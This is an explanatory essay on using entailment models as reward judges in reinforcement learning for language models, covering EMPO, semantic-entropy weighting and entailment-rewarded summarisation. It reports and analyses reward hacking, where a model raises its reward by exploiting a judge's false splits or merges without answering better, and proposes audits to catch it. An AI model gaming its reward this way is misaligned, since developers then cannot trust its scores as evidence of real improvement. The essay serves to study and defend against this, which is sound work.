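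For general questions, EMPO used a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge whether two answers were equivalent. Training with EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for GRPO. The untrained model scored 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples, so much of EMPO's gain probably came from learning the expected format.

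An earlier version of EMPO used DeBERTa to group free-form answers. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues, poor grouping led to "frequent reward hacking", in which the model raised its reward without answering better, so they replaced DeBERTa with the small language model. This is a useful warning, but they give no error rates or examples of the hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists DeBERTa-v3-large as EMPO's judge for free-form answers, which doesn't match the set-up behind the published results.

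### How false splits can reward a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Six answers are right, but they come in three wordings, which appear three times, twice and once. The other four are wrong and identically worded. The table shows EMPO's reward for these answers.

| Answers | Reward, correct groups | Advantage | Reward, false splits | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, three with one wording | 0.6 | +0.82 | 0.3 | 0 |
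| Right, two with another wording | 0.6 | +0.82 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Right, one with a third wording | 0.6 | +0.82 | 0.1 | −2 |
| Wrong, four with one wording | 0.4 | −1.22 | 0.4 | +1 |

Training makes the right answer more likely when the groups are correct, but the false splits make it favour the wrong answer. The next round then starts with a model that gives the wrong answer more often. If the wrong answer had been the most common to begin with, training would have rewarded it even with perfect grouping.

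False splits also reward uniform wording. If all ten answers are right but the judge separates seven from three over wording, each of the seven gets a reward of 0.7 and each of the three gets 0.3. Training then moves the model towards the more common wording, which lowers its entropy without teaching it any new fact. A fall in entropy during training is therefore weak evidence of learning unless accuracy rises too. In the mathematical experiment, Zhang, Wu and colleagues tracked accuracy on the training questions and found that it rose.

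False merges could teach a model to be vague. If a judge accepts a vague answer as equivalent to several specific ones, the vague answer joins the largest group and gets a high reward. The published experiments with EMPO don't establish whether training has this effect.

EMPO skips questions with very low or very high entropy to avoid training on those that are already settled or whose answers are too mixed to learn from. But it computes this entropy from the same entailment clusters. If the entailment model wrongly separates answers with the same meaning, a settled question can look moderately uncertain and enter training, where the model being trained learns to prefer one wording.

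### Does entropy remove the useful questions?

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* that reducing updates on high-entropy questions could weaken the most useful part of the training, even if the entailment model judged meaning perfectly. When a model gives varied answers to a question, often some earn a reward and others don't, and GRPO learns from these differences in reward.

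They tested several methods on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, plain GRPO reached 66.2% accuracy, GRPO with updates weighted by semantic entropy reached 71.8%, and their own best method reached 73.8%. EMPO, which had no access to the correct answers, reached 57.4%. Weighting by entropy helped overall, which counts against the strongest version of their objection.

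Their best method still groups answers by entailment, but it measures how far apart the groups are using sentence embeddings. It also strengthens updates on questions whose rewards vary widely. If the entailment model splits ten answers into two groups of five with a cosine similarity of 0.95, the measured disagreement is only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a false split between close paraphrases has little effect. But sentence encoders can give contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91, which would produce a disagreement of just 0.011 for the same split. The method could therefore give a real contradiction almost as little weight as a difference in wording.

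A simpler version that used only embeddings reached 72.6% on NarrativeQA, so the entailment groups seem to have added little. The experiment measured accuracy after training but did not check the groups by hand, so it can't show how often the judge was wrong.

### Entailment as a reward for summaries

Some training uses an entailment model without any clustering. A faithful summary should follow from the article it summarises, so *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) rewarded summaries by the log-probability that the article entails them. The entailment model was a large T5 model trained on ANLI, a deliberately difficult entailment dataset. A setting $\alpha$ balanced this reward against a penalty for moving the summariser far from its starting point.

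They also used the same entailment model once, as a filter, to remove the 40% of training summaries that it did not classify as entailed. They then did ordinary fine-tuning on the rest, which allows a comparison between filtering and repeated optimisation. For most methods, three people rated each of 100 summaries and answered "no" if anything in a summary lacked support in the article.

| Training | Entailed, according to the judge | Supported, according to people | Average length |
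|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 tokens |
| Fine-tuning after filtering | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 tokens |
| Reinforcement, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 tokens |
| Reinforcement, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 tokens |

Reinforcement learning with the weaker penalty raised the judge's rating by 31 points over ordinary fine-tuning and the human rating by 29. Filtering raised the judge's rating by 11 points and the human rating by 4. The human ratings have margins of error of about five points. The gains from reinforcement learning were therefore largely real, which is good evidence that optimising for an entailment model need not end in exploiting its errors.

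The entailment model still accepted many more summaries than the human raters did. Even if it accepted every summary that people accepted, about 40% of those it accepted after the strongest training contained something unsupported. The summaries also became shorter and copied more words from the article, which makes entailment easier to achieve, though people also rated them as more concise and better at covering the main point.

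This result doesn't apply directly to grouping. The summariser needed entailment in only one direction, so leaving out details did not count against it. The judge was also trained on harder data than the DeBERTa model that most uncertainty methods use.

### Why repeated optimisation is harder on a judge

A filter can increase the share of a flaw by only a limited amount, because it selects from existing text and can't create more flawed examples. If 1% of the summaries have a flaw that the judge never detects, and the judge keeps 60% of the summaries, at most 1.7% of those it keeps will have the flaw.

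Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the model can produce more of whatever scores well. If training by the method of Roit and colleagues reached its optimum, the probability of a summary $y$ would be

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, p(y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $p$ is the judge's probability of entailment. The exponent is 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and 9 when it is 0.1. Suppose the judge gives a flawed kind of summary a probability of 1 and everything else 0.6. If the flawed kind starts at 1%, it grows to 7% with the stronger penalty and 50% with the weaker one. The same arithmetic applies to a good feature that the judge rightly favours, which may be why the weaker penalty produced the best summaries in the human ratings.

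Rare errors therefore matter in repeated training. A judge can be right about 95% of a model's current answers and still have a weakness that those answers seldom expose, and reinforcement learning pushes the model toward answers that exploit it. This argument rests on the mathematics of the method, and the DeBERTa version of EMPO is consistent with it. However, the summarisation experiment shows that a good judge and a penalty can control the problem.

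### Random and systematic errors

One reply to all this is that training tolerates mistakes in labels. If errors are random, they tend to cancel out over many examples. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a question with features $x$ deserves the label "high entropy". If false splits wrongly turn a share $a$ of the "low" labels into "high", and false merges turn a share $b$ of the "high" labels into "low", the detector learns

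$$\tilde\eta(x) = a + (1 - a - b)\,\eta(x).$$

If $a + b$ is less than one and both rates are the same for all questions, this preserves the order of the questions. With enough data, the detector ranks them as well as it would if every label were correct.

The reply fails when the error rates depend on $x$. Suppose 10% of questions with long answers should be labeled "high", and their false-split rate is 48%. The detector learns a probability of 0.53 for them. Suppose also that half of the questions with short answers should be labeled "high", and the judge always groups those answers correctly. The detector learns a probability of 0.50 for these, so it ranks the long-answer questions as more uncertain although they are more reliable. More training data would reinforce this wrong ranking.

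Abstention training shows a similar difference. If a random 30% of the questions a model knows the answer to are labeled "I don't know", a model that always picks the most likely response will still answer new questions of that kind, because answering remains more likely than abstaining. In the earlier example with longer answers, 74% of the known questions would have that label, and the model would probably learn to abstain on all such questions.

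The preference experiment by Tian and colleagues seems to contradict this, since a consistent error may have done less harm there than errors in both directions. But preference training compares two responses to the same prompt, so an error that lowers both scores equally cancels out. Training on detector or abstention data compares different questions, and an error that affects only some of them doesn't cancel. Developers therefore need to know whether a judge's errors differ between the items their training compares, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

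### Checks on the training data

A hand audit of a filter should include rejected questions, to find false splits, and kept questions, to find false merges. If an audit of 200 randomly chosen kept questions finds none with mixed answers, the true share of such questions among those kept is probably below 1.5%. Comparing the rejected and kept sets by topic and answer length would show whether the filter removed some kinds of question more than others.

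Another check is to use a second judge that works differently. Roit and colleagues evaluated their summaries with a metric based on questions and answers, and the score rose from 41.1 to 54.8 with the weaker penalty. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several metrics to choose preference pairs for training. A second judge helps less if it shares the first one's weaknesses. For example, two classifiers trained on MultiNLI may both rely on word overlap and accept the same false merge.

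Human labels on held-out examples are the strongest check. Tian and colleagues hired people to verify claims against Wikipedia for one of their tuned Llama-1 models. Human-rated accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%, while FActScore rose from 67% to 92%, so FActScore overstated accuracy but measured the improvement well. However, they checked the model trained on preferences derived from FActScore, not the one trained on agreement between samples.

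Reinforcement learning requires audits of the judge during training as well as before it, because the model's answers change as it learns. Developers can save the model at several points, have people label a few hundred pairs of its current answers, and compute the judge's rates of false splits and false merges each time. If the reward keeps rising while the judge's agreement with people falls, the model is learning to exploit the judge's errors, and training should stop or continue with a better judge.
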